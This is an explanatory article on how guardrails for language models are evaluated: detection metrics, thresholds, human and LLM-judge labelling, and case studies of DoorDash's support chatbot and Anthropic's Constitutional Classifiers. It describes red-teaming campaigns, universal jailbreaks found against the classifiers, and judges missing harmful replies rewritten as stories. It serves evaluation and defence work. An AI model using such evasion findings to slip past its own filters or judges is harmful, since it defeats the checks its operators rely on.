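# How LLM guardrails are tested, and how far self-reported results can be trusted

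## What guardrails are and what is counted when they are tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. Many companies that build chatbots, search assistants and software agents on LLMs add a guardrail, which is a filter or check outside the main model that blocks, flags or changes inputs, outputs or actions. A bank might use one to stop its assistant from giving illegal investment advice. Other guardrails screen for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules) or prompt injections (instructions planted in the material a model reads).

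Reports on guardrails often give a figure for how well they work, such as the share of attacks they catch. Readers need to know which part of the system the tester measured and what they counted to understand that figure, and how far they can trust it depends a good deal on who the tester was.

### Where a guardrail sits

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model and can block it. An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. After a block, the system usually replaces the answer with a stock refusal, according to *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

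A groundedness check is an output filter that compares an answer with the documents the model was supposed to use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one, and its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source text names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. A user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "London" gets a low grounding score because it contradicts the source. The answer "The capital of UK is London" agrees with the source but gets a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the question. The operator sets a minimum for each score, such as 0.7, and the check blocks anything below it. Because the check compares answers only with the source, an answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken document should pass.

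An agent is an LLM system that can act through tools by running commands, writing to databases or sending requests to other services, so its actions need checking as well as its text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes gates that inspect a planned action and reject or alter it before it runs. A text filter is a poor substitute for such a gate, as *AgentTrust* (2026) illustrates with a command that wipes a whole disk. A content moderator's verdict on the command will depend on the surrounding text, but what matters is that the deletion can't be undone. Some systems place checks at several points. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents, has hooks for checks on the input, before and after a tool call, and on the final output, and the chain stops at the first denial.

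Guardrails are separate from the model's own refusals. Training a model to decline harmful requests changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, while adding a guardrail does not change the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents the two as layers of one defence, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) treats guardrails as an addition to safety training. This matters for testing because a jailbreak has to get past both. If an attack fails, the guardrail may have stopped it or the model may have refused, and a tester who looks only at the final answer may not be able to tell which.

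### The main kinds

Keyword rules are the simplest guardrails. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a word filter that blocks exact matches to a ready-made list of profanities or a custom list of up to 10,000 entries, each at most three words long. The filter is predictable, but paraphrases get through. AWS's *Create your guardrail* shows that operators can also turn on filters for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data in the same product.

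Small classifiers learn from labelled examples to sort text into classes. A current example is Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (weights), tiny by LLM standards. It labels a prompt benign or malicious. According to Meta's download page for the larger version, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, "malicious" covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. The classifier is therefore not meant to catch plainly worded requests for something dangerous, and a test set full of them would not measure how well it does its job. Other small classifiers check for more. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 300 million parameters that sorts prompts and responses into 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass.

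Guard models are language models that their makers have trained or prompted to judge content as safe or unsafe. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces one with 3 billion parameters. The operator supplies a yes/no question, for instance whether a text promotes violence, and the software turns the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a single number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

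Any score above 0.5 counts as a violation. Many other guard models apply a fixed list of harms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes both types in its comparison of moderators on social media posts. Llama Guard 4 uses its built-in categories unless the tester overrides them. Shieldstral required ten calls per post, one for each harm label in the policy.

For the last kind of guardrail, a developer writes the rules into a prompt and asks a general LLM whether a text breaks them. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, works this way. Its documentation, *govuk-chat*, describes one LLM call that checks whether a question is a jailbreak attempt and returns pass or fail, and another that checks the drafted answer and returns the numbers of any rules it breaks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares this approach with a search for similar known texts, a hybrid of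 the two and a fine-tuned classifier. It selects the prompted model for both inputs and outputs, citing its balance of speed, simple deployment and ability to cope with different agents.

Guardrails developed from moderation classifiers, such as those in OpenAI's Moderation API, which are trained on thousands of labelled examples but are not given the written policy behind the labels. According to *Opir* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard (2023) pioneered the guard model by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLM on six categories of harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists two successors from 2024 built on newer base models. Some makers have since moved to models that take the operator's own policy as input at the time of use, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) and Shieldstral.

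Different kinds of guardrails are also used together. In sensitive areas such as biology, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes what they flag to a slower reasoning model. A test result for either part alone would not measure how well the combined system works.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts through an input filter. People have labelled 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless. Each prompt ends up in one of four cells (the numbers are invented):

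| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful prompts | 80 caught | 20 missed |
| 900 harmless prompts | 45 wrongly blocked | 855 rightly passed |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, a comparison of commercial and open-source tools, use the standard formulas:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
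|---|---|---|
| Recall (detection rate) | 80 / 100 harmful | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 20 / 100 harmful | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 45 / 900 harmless | 5% |
| Precision | 80 / 125 blocked | 64% |
| Accuracy | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| F1 score | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |

A seller could truthfully describe this filter as 93.5% accurate, even though it misses a fifth of the harmful prompts and more than a third of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Precision falls when harmful prompts are rarer in real traffic than in the test.

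Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A filter that blocked nothing at all would score 90% here, because 900 of the 1,000 prompts are harmless. Something close to this happens with real products. Zizzo and colleagues ran 15 defences on 9,543 benign and 1,844 malicious prompts, and OpenAI's moderation classifier reached an accuracy of 0.865 with a recall of 0.171. Doing nothing would have earned about 0.84 on that set. (In fairness to OpenAI, the tool moderates harmful content, and the testers were using it to detect jailbreaks.)

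F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It does not count the harmless prompts correctly let through, so when a test set is mostly harmful, a filter can score well while blocking many harmless prompts. Palit and Woods built a set of 500 prompts, 75.8% of them malicious. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a general model prompted to act as a classifier, had the best F1 in their first test, 0.903, but wrongly blocked 43.8% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, wrongly blocked only 5.7% but had an F1 of 0.659. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored about 0.86, higher than any of the dedicated security tools. Palit and Woods concluded that the general model has too many false positives to be usable. *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, but an operator cannot tell from that figure alone how many ordinary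 users the model would turn away.

Attack success rate has two meanings in this literature. Palit and Woods count an attack as successful if the detector labels it benign. Wang and colleagues also require the model to produce the harmful answer, and they use "pass-guardrail rate" for the share of attacks that get past the filter. If all 100 harmful prompts in the example are attacks, and the model behind the filter refuses 15 of the 20 that get through, the attack success rate is 20% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

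Better engineering cannot eliminate both kinds of error for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block all forbidden outputs and allow all permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof does not establish how often errors occur in practice, so measuring that requires testing.

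### What the claim is about

A published figure may describe the classifier alone, the model together with its guardrail, or the product as customers use it, and one web page can mix these. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 classifier, tested alone, has a recall of 97.5% on English prompts when the threshold (the score above which it blocks) allows a false-positive rate of 1%. Further down the same page, Meta reports that the classifier scores 81.2% for attack prevention, at a 3% loss of usefulness, in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents. The second figure measures the classifier as part of a larger system, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

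Results for a model tested with its guardrail depend heavily on the model. In the worked example, the main model refused 15 of the 20 prompts that the filter missed. If the same filter were paired with a model that refused only 5 of them, the attack success rate in the stricter sense would rise from 5% to 15%.

A deployed product also has cases that the guardrail never sees. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a developer has to split longer inputs and scan every piece. In the AWS product, text that a developer marks as a grounding source goes to the groundedness check and skips the word, topic and content filters, unless the developer marks it for those as well. An operator can also set the check to report a problem without blocking anything. AWS warns that if the answer streams to the user as the model writes it, an irrelevant response may be flagged only after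 the user has received all of it. For agents, *guardscope* (2026) studies which actions runtime controls check.

Coverage can matter more than classifier quality. If 20 of the 100 harmful items in the example arrived by a route that the filter does not scan, and the filter caught 80% of the rest, it would stop 64. The classifier's recall would still be 80%, but the end-to-end rate, which also counts the items the filter does not scan, would be 64%.

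### Who ran the test, and on what

An internal benchmark is a test set that a company builds and scores itself, and usually does not publish. Meta's 97.5% comes from what its download page describes as a "private benchmark" built with datasets separate from the training data. A public baseline is a published test set, or a result on one, that anyone can use for comparison.

A self-reported result is one that the product's maker measured and published. In a commissioned test, an outside body that the maker pays or appoints does the measuring. A test is independent if the maker has no control over its design, running or publication. Self-reported results can rest on public data as well as internal data. In its launch post for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI reported that the new models beat its much larger gpt-5-thinking on an internal test set, but that gpt-5-thinking was marginally ahead on ToxicChat,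 a public set of chatbot queries. Publishing both results counts in OpenAI's favour, but both are self-reported because OpenAI ran the tests.

Buyers usually see the self-reported figure first because the maker has the product before anyone else, can have a number ready on launch day, and controls the pages where people read about the product or download it. Meta now tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, and the download page shows them the 97.5%. News coverage also repeats such figures. When Amazon launched its groundedness check in July 2024, Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024) repeated the company's claim that it could remove as much as 75% of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in summaries and in answers drawn from retrieved documents. That figure is a maximum, so a reader who remembers only the 75% will expect too much.

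Independent testers start later than a product's makers and need access to the product. In August 2024, Palit and Woods looked for formal studies of the market in LLM security tools and found none. They identified 13 products, nine of them proprietary, and asked the makers for trials or limited access. Only four of the nine makers offered a free trial. The comparison, published in 2025, has results for seven of the 13 products.

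## How a company tests its own guardrail

A company that tests its own guardrail usually starts with a written policy, collects test items, labels them and sets a threshold. It then compares the system with the guardrail off and on, tries the guardrail on live traffic, and keeps checking it after launch. A mistake in one step can affect all the later ones. For example, a vague policy leads to inconsistent labels, which make all the later results unreliable.

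Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described most of these steps for its Constitutional Classifiers. These guardrails screen prompts and replies and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Writing the policy and collecting test items

The policy turns the law and the company's own rules into categories that a labeller can apply to a single message. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's policy as a "constitution" with a list of harmful topics, such as producing restricted chemicals, and a list of harmless ones, such as school chemistry and cleaning products. Adding training examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because they learned more precisely where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies.

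Policies go wrong on borderline cases. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that checks replies against written policies, gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnoses. Unless the policy explains where wellness advice ends and diagnosis begins, careful labellers will disagree about replies near that line.

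Test items come from logs or from a generator. Logs contain real user prompts, but few harmful ones, so a team often uses a classifier to find the relevant conversations, and it finds mostly the cases it already recognises. Sharma and colleagues used a Claude model to pick chemistry conversations out of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and kept only those that the model labelled with at least 99% confidence. That was reasonable for measuring wrongful refusals, but a set of harmful prompts chosen this way would be too easy a test.

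To generate attacks, Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreak techniques and kept only the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude not trained to refuse. This removes garbled attacks that pose no threat, but it also means that the starting failure rate was measured on attacks chosen because they worked on that model. Claude without classifiers failed 86% of the time on the filtered set and about 14% of the time on a random sample of prompts from red-teamers (people a company invites to attack its system). The two tests used different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and different grading rules, but the prompts probably explain most of the gap, because even the helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the red-teamers' prompts.

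The team also has to keep test items out of the training data. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attacks of types that were not used to train the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the next generation of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Splitting by person is stricter than splitting at random, because one attacker's prompts tend to resemble each other.

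### Human labels

Someone then has to decide which items break the policy. If at least two people label each item, the team can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most items are harmless, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

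Suppose two people label 1,000 prompts, each marks 100 as harmful, and they agree on 940. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. They agree on 94% of all prompts, but of the 130 that at least one of them marked as harmful, both marked only 70. If the team took the first person's labels as the truth, the second person would have a recall of 70%. A guardrail with 95% recall against those labels would be matching one person's labelling habits more closely than a trained colleague did.

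Suleymanov and colleagues report a kappa of 0.786 for three people who labelled replies to nine kinds of attack under a published safety policy. With three or more labellers, researchers average kappa across the pairs or use a related formula. A score of 0.786 is good agreement by the usual standards, but the labellers still disagreed on a fair number of items. A team can settle disputes by majority vote or discussion. If it drops the disputed items instead, the test becomes easier and every product scores higher.

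### LLM judges and their errors

People are too slow to grade every reply in a large test, so companies use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The judge also makes mistakes, so a company needs to measure them before it trusts the result.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges on 100 model replies. Three people had labelled the replies by majority vote, half as harmful and half as harmless. The researchers then had an LLM rewrite the replies in other styles, including as stories. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels gave every story version the same label as its original.

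| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Harmful replies missed when told as a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

Each group has only 50 replies, so one reply moves a rate by two percentage points and small differences mean little. HarmBench's jump from 12% to 36% is large enough to worry about. When Eiras and colleagues altered the replies to mislead the judges, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the originals, missed every harmful reply.

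The effect on a published figure is easy to work out. If f is the true failure rate, m is the share of failures that the judge misses, and w is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, then:

measured failure rate = f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × w

If a guardrail cuts true failures from 4% to 2%, a judge with WildGuard's error rates on the original replies (m = 2% and w = 12%) would report a fall from 15.4% to 13.7%. A real cut of 50% would look like one of 11%, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the true failures. A company has good reason to investigate false alarms, since they make its product look worse, but less incentive to search for failures that the judge missed.

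A judge's accuracy depends on its prompt as well as on the model. Suleymanov and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B as a judge on eight test sets. Its average accuracy was 0.63 with a simple prompt and 0.86 with a prompt that asked for reasoning. On one set, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.89. A company that names its judge model but not the prompt therefore omits a detail that can decide the result.

An LLM judge may also fail to apply a company's own policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, some general models and some built for safety. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they already treated as safe. If a bank forbids investment advice, its judge could still pass a polite, accurate stock tip because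 the tip isn't harmful in the ordinary sense. Good scores on a public test of dangerous content would not reveal this problem.

Regular human checks are the standard remedy. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes labelling a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. When the two differed, the team changed the judge's prompt or the model. For each release, engineers also reviewed 5–10% of the regression suite, the fixed set of tests rerun after every change.

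### When the same model family guards and judges

A judge's errors distort a test most when they match the guardrail's, because the failures the judge needs to catch are the ones the guardrail missed. A judge from the same model family was probably trained on similar data, so it may miss the same disguised attacks.

Suppose a guardrail misses 20 of 100 harmful replies (invented numbers again), and the judge used to check it overlooks 10 of the 100. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the guardrail's, it would overlook about 2 of the 20 misses, and the company would report about 18 failures. A related judge might overlook 8 of the 20, and the company would then report 12. If the company used the same model with the same instructions for both jobs, the judge would find almost none of the misses, and the guardrail would look nearly perfect however bad it was.

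Some indirect evidence suggests that related models make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, with two classifiers they had fine-tuned from LLMs. On jailbreak attempts, the two LLM classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the larger LLM classifier. Pairing the probe with the larger LLM classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two LLM classifiers. These systems were all guards rather than judges, but in either role a second system adds more if it fails in different ways from the first.

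Anthropic's own tests have this weakness to some degree, because the classifiers come from Claude models and the grading rubrics of Sharma and colleagues come from a Claude model's replies. The grader checks each reply for specific facts listed in the rubric, which is a different task from deciding whether a text looks dangerous, so the grader and the classifiers should share fewer errors. Regrading a sample with human experts or another company's model would show how much this difference helps, but the main text of the paper reports no such check.

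### Choosing a threshold

Once the items have labels, the team runs the guardrail on them and picks the score above which the guardrail will block an item. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding wrongful refusals under fixed limits, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations.

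If a team chooses a guardrail's settings on the same items it uses for the final score, some of the apparent gain will be luck. Cunningham and colleagues did this openly in one analysis, where they chose the weighting for each pair of classifiers that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. They also showed that equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so the distortion there is probably small. Readers can judge this only because the paper explains how the weights were chosen.

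### Recall is not the same as benefit

The company next sends the same harmful prompts to the product with the guardrail off and with it on, and grades the replies. The difference between the two failure rates is the guardrail's benefit. A company that skips the "off" run and publishes recall instead often overstates that benefit, because the main model refuses many harmful prompts by itself.

Suppose that a model with no guardrail answers 4% of harmful prompts. The company adds a guardrail that catches 90% of all harmful prompts but only half of those that the model would have answered. For 1,000 harmful prompts, the counts are:

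| | Guardrail catches | Guardrail misses |
|---|---|---|
| 960 prompts the model would refuse | 880 | 80 |
| 40 prompts the model would answer | 20 | 20 |

The guardrail's recall is 90% (900 out of 1,000), but it reduces the number of harmful answers users receive by only 50%, from 40 (4% of prompts) to 20 (2%). The 880 catches in the top row prevent no harmful answers, because the model would have refused those prompts anyway.

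If the model alone answers a fraction *a* of harmful prompts, and the guardrail catches a fraction *r* of those, the remaining failure rate is *a* × (1 − *r*). Overall recall does not appear in the formula. If the guardrail in the example had caught 90% of the 40 dangerous prompts too, only 0.4% of harmful prompts would have led to harmful answers. In practice, *r* is often lower than overall recall, because a prompt disguised well enough to get past the model's training may also get past a filter.

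A guardrail's recall need not be lower on the attacks that defeat the model, because a company can train the guardrail on exactly those attacks. In the red-team sample of Sharma and colleagues, the classifiers reduced failures from about 14% to 0.5%, so they stopped roughly 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is a stronger result than 96% recall on all harmful prompts.

Testers also need to separate the refusals a guardrail adds from the model's own. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. Only the 3.4% is attributable to the guardrail. Results from testing the classifiers alone would also include any conversations they blocked that Claude would have refused anyway.

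### Live traffic

In observe-only mode, also called shadow deployment, the guardrail scores live conversations but blocks nothing. The team learns what share of real traffic the guardrail would have blocked. It then has to read the flagged conversations to find out how many were flagged by mistake, and label some unflagged ones to find out what the guardrail missed. Because users never see a block, the trial can't show how they would respond to one.

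A randomised test can show how users react to the guardrail. The company switches it on for a random half of its users and off for the rest, then compares complaints, requests for a human agent and failures in a hand-labelled sample from each group. Some blocked users will give up, and others will rephrase until they get an answer, which can undo part of the benefit that the offline test predicted. The company should randomise by user, not by message, so that nobody gets both versions.

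Serious failures are rare, so a randomised test needs a great many users to detect a change in how often they happen. It would also be hard to justify turning off a guardrail against weapons-related requests for half the users. A company could more easily run the test on a product such as a support chatbot, where a failure usually means a wrong answer. Neither DoorDash nor Anthropic reports a randomised live test in the publications discussed here.

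After launch, the team samples conversations, collects new attacks and adds the failures it finds to its tests. This catches problems that no score for the classifier alone would show. During Anthropic's red-teaming, the classifier flagged a harmful reply, but a software error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so one participant seemed to have beaten the system completely. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from such cases that a company has to test the whole system from end to end. As the test suite grows, however, it fills up with problems that the team has already fixed, so a high pass rate is little evidence of how the system will handle the next one.

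### DoorDash's 90% and 99%

The delivery company DoorDash has a chatbot that answers couriers' questions using its help articles. In September 2024, Jia, Wang and colleagues reported in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that a guardrail had reduced the chatbot's hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. The models they mention, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long out of date, but companies still publish claims like these.

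The guardrail works in two stages. A cheap check first measures how closely the reply matches passages in the help articles. If the match is poor, an LLM checks whether the reply is grounded in the articles, fits the conversation and follows company policy. DoorDash chose this design because sending every reply to a more sophisticated guardrail was too slow and expensive. The design seems to leave a gap, since a reply that copies an article closely but gets one number wrong could pass the first check and never reach the second.

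Jia and colleagues give no starting rate for either claim. A 90% cut could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.1%, and the first chatbot would still hallucinate 20 times as often as the second. They also don't say how many conversations the figures cover, over what period, or whether people or an LLM counted the hallucinations. DoorDash does use an LLM judge, and a human team reviews random transcripts to keep it calibrated, which is good practice. But the post gives no error rate for the judge, and if similar models filtered the replies and counted the failures, the 90% figure would be partly circular.

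DoorDash also doesn't report how often the guardrail rejects good replies. When the guardrail rejects a reply, DoorDash can try again or pass the courier to a human agent. A guardrail that rejected a third of all good replies could still achieve the same 90% cut, but couriers would wait longer. Because of these omissions, readers cannot estimate how often the chatbot was wrong before or after the change, though the claim may still be true.

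### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic disclosed far more. The abstract of Sharma and colleagues' paper reports over 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably draws detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. It also reports a rise of only 0.38 percentage points in refusals. These results come from two different systems, though a quick reader could assume they describe one.

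The red-teamers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions. The participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, by the central estimate. None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, according to an LLM grader that used the rubrics. Sharma and colleagues believe that the grader overstated the attackers' success, since it gave high marks to long replies of little practical use. The result is impressive, but the prototype refused too much traffic to be practical to deploy.

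The 0.38 points come from a later version with a narrower policy covering only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested this version on the filtered synthetic attacks, about 10,000 according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, its own summary of the work, and the failure rate fell from 86% to under 5%. In this test, the LLM grader counted a reply as a failure if, among other conditions, it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's replies. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to a policy like the prototype's. That version's refusal rate on live traffic was about 1.74%, and the red-teamers had not specifically attacked it either.

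The researchers measured refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, so the rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers wrongly blocked a much larger share of chemistry questions, 1.5% of those in MMLU, a public exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder one. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%. The main text doesn't report the grader's error rate against human experts or how many of the extra refusals involved harmless requests. The paper also omits some details of the method for security reasons.

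Later attacks weakened the robustness claim for the first generation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues then tested their own implementation of the older design and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these worked on all eight. The paper compares that system with three newer ones:

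| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

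Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in observe-only mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with a figure of 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of 87%. But the older figure came from a different version of the classifiers, a different Claude model and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The fall is only about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in their table, which is listed at 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. A conference version of the abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead leads with the two-stage system's rate of 0.036%.

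The strongest gain is in cost, which fell by more than 96% from the previous generation. The evidence for better robustness is thinner. At the old rate, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They found one, which could partly be luck. The test conditions also changed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, altered the rewards and gave participants sample questions with scoring rubrics, which should have made attacks easier. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the December trial, the paper does not report the number of conversations or the share of flags that were mistakes.

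### Where in-house tests have the advantage

A company can test its guardrail on its own traffic, which outsiders cannot see. The same Anthropic classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on Claude.ai conversations and wrongly blocked 26% of hard chemistry questions. An outside tester using public chemistry sets could have measured the effect on specialists, but not how often ordinary customers would notice the guardrail. Likewise, no public test contains the questions DoorDash's couriers ask or the company's help articles.

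A company can also test its guardrail against the policy it wants to enforce. Public test sets use their own definitions of harm, so a healthcare firm that allows wellness advice but forbids diagnosis would have to relabel much of the material before the scores were meaningful. In-house labellers can work directly from the firm's policy and ask the people who wrote it about unclear cases.

Keeping test items secret also stops rival developers from training on them and attackers from practising on them. But the company's own engineers can still overfit the guardrail to those items, perhaps without meaning to, if they adjust it after every run until the score improves. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to this kind of overfitting, and they recommend having people regularly attack the guardrail as a check. A team can also hold back some items and use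 them only once, just before it publishes a figure.

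## From test counts to a claim: thresholds, base rates and sampling error

After a company tests its guardrail on labelled items, it has to turn the counts into a claim. The same guardrail can look excellent or useless depending on where the company sets the threshold and what share of the test items is harmful. If the test is small, much of the result can be due to chance.

### What moving the threshold does

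Take the filter from the worked example at the start, which caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 45 of 900 harmless ones. Suppose it did so at a threshold of 0.5. At other thresholds the counts might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 135 | 92% | 15% | 41% | 0.56 |
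| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 9 | 55% | 1% | 86% | 0.67 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 12 more harmful prompts and turns away 90 more harmless users. That might be a good trade for a filter against weapons requests and a bad one for a shop's support chatbot. All three rows show the same classifier at different thresholds, so a company that publishes the 92% from the top row and the 1% from the bottom row is combining results that no single threshold produces.

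A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But most of that area lies at false-positive rates that no operator would accept, so a guardrail can get a larger area by doing well at a false-positive rate of, for example, 40%.

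A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead, and researchers often summarise it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This measure is more sensitive to wrongly blocked items when harm is rare. It also depends on the mix of the test set, since random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items. An AUPRC of 0.80 is therefore poor on a set that is 76% harmful and very good on one that is 5% harmful.

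### How one threshold can reverse a ranking

F1 is calculated at a single threshold, so it depends partly on where a product's scores fall. If a developer squares every score a guardrail produces, so that 0.6 becomes 0.36, the items stay in the same order and both curves stay the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, every item that used to score between 0.5 and about 0.7 now gets through, and F1 changes.

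This can rank the weaker product first. Suppose a rival to the filter above catches 50 harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly blocks only two harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.66, against 0.71 for the original. At a threshold of 0.3, the rival catches 70 harmful prompts and wrongly blocks nine harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. At that same rate, the original catches 55.

Real guard models show the same reversal. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduced a guard model called LLaDA-Guard and compared it with 12 others, using both AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. These are some of their results, multiplied by 100:

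| Guard model and test set | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, ToxicChat | 90.5 | 69.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B, ToxicChat | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, average of six sets | 94.1 | 82.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B, average of six sets | 92.7 | 84.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.9 | 26.2 |

Qwen3Guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones more reliably than LLaDA-Guard does, but LLaDA-Guard has the higher F1. In the most extreme case, ShieldGemma ranks the items well but has an F1 of 26, probably because few of its scores reach the 0.5 threshold, and a lower threshold would recover much of the loss.

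Lek and colleagues defend 0.5 because an operator often doesn't know the real share of harmful traffic and so can't tune the threshold to it. That is a fair point, but the choice also determines whether their own model comes first, as readers can see because they publish both measures. The ordering matters more than F1 at 0.5 to an operator who can adjust the threshold, while the results at the maker's own setting are more relevant to one who can't.

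Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is usually the easiest figure to compare. The tester sets each product's threshold so that it blocks, for example, 1% of harmless items, then reports how many harmful items each one catches. Meta's 97.5% for Prompt Guard 2 is this kind of figure. It isn't affected by how a product spreads its scores or by the share of the test set that is harmful, but it depends on which harmless items the tester used, because small talk is easier to let through than chemistry homework. The tester also needs the raw scores, which some products don't reveal, and many harmless items. With only 121, a 1% false-positive rate means blocking about one prompt.

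### Calibration

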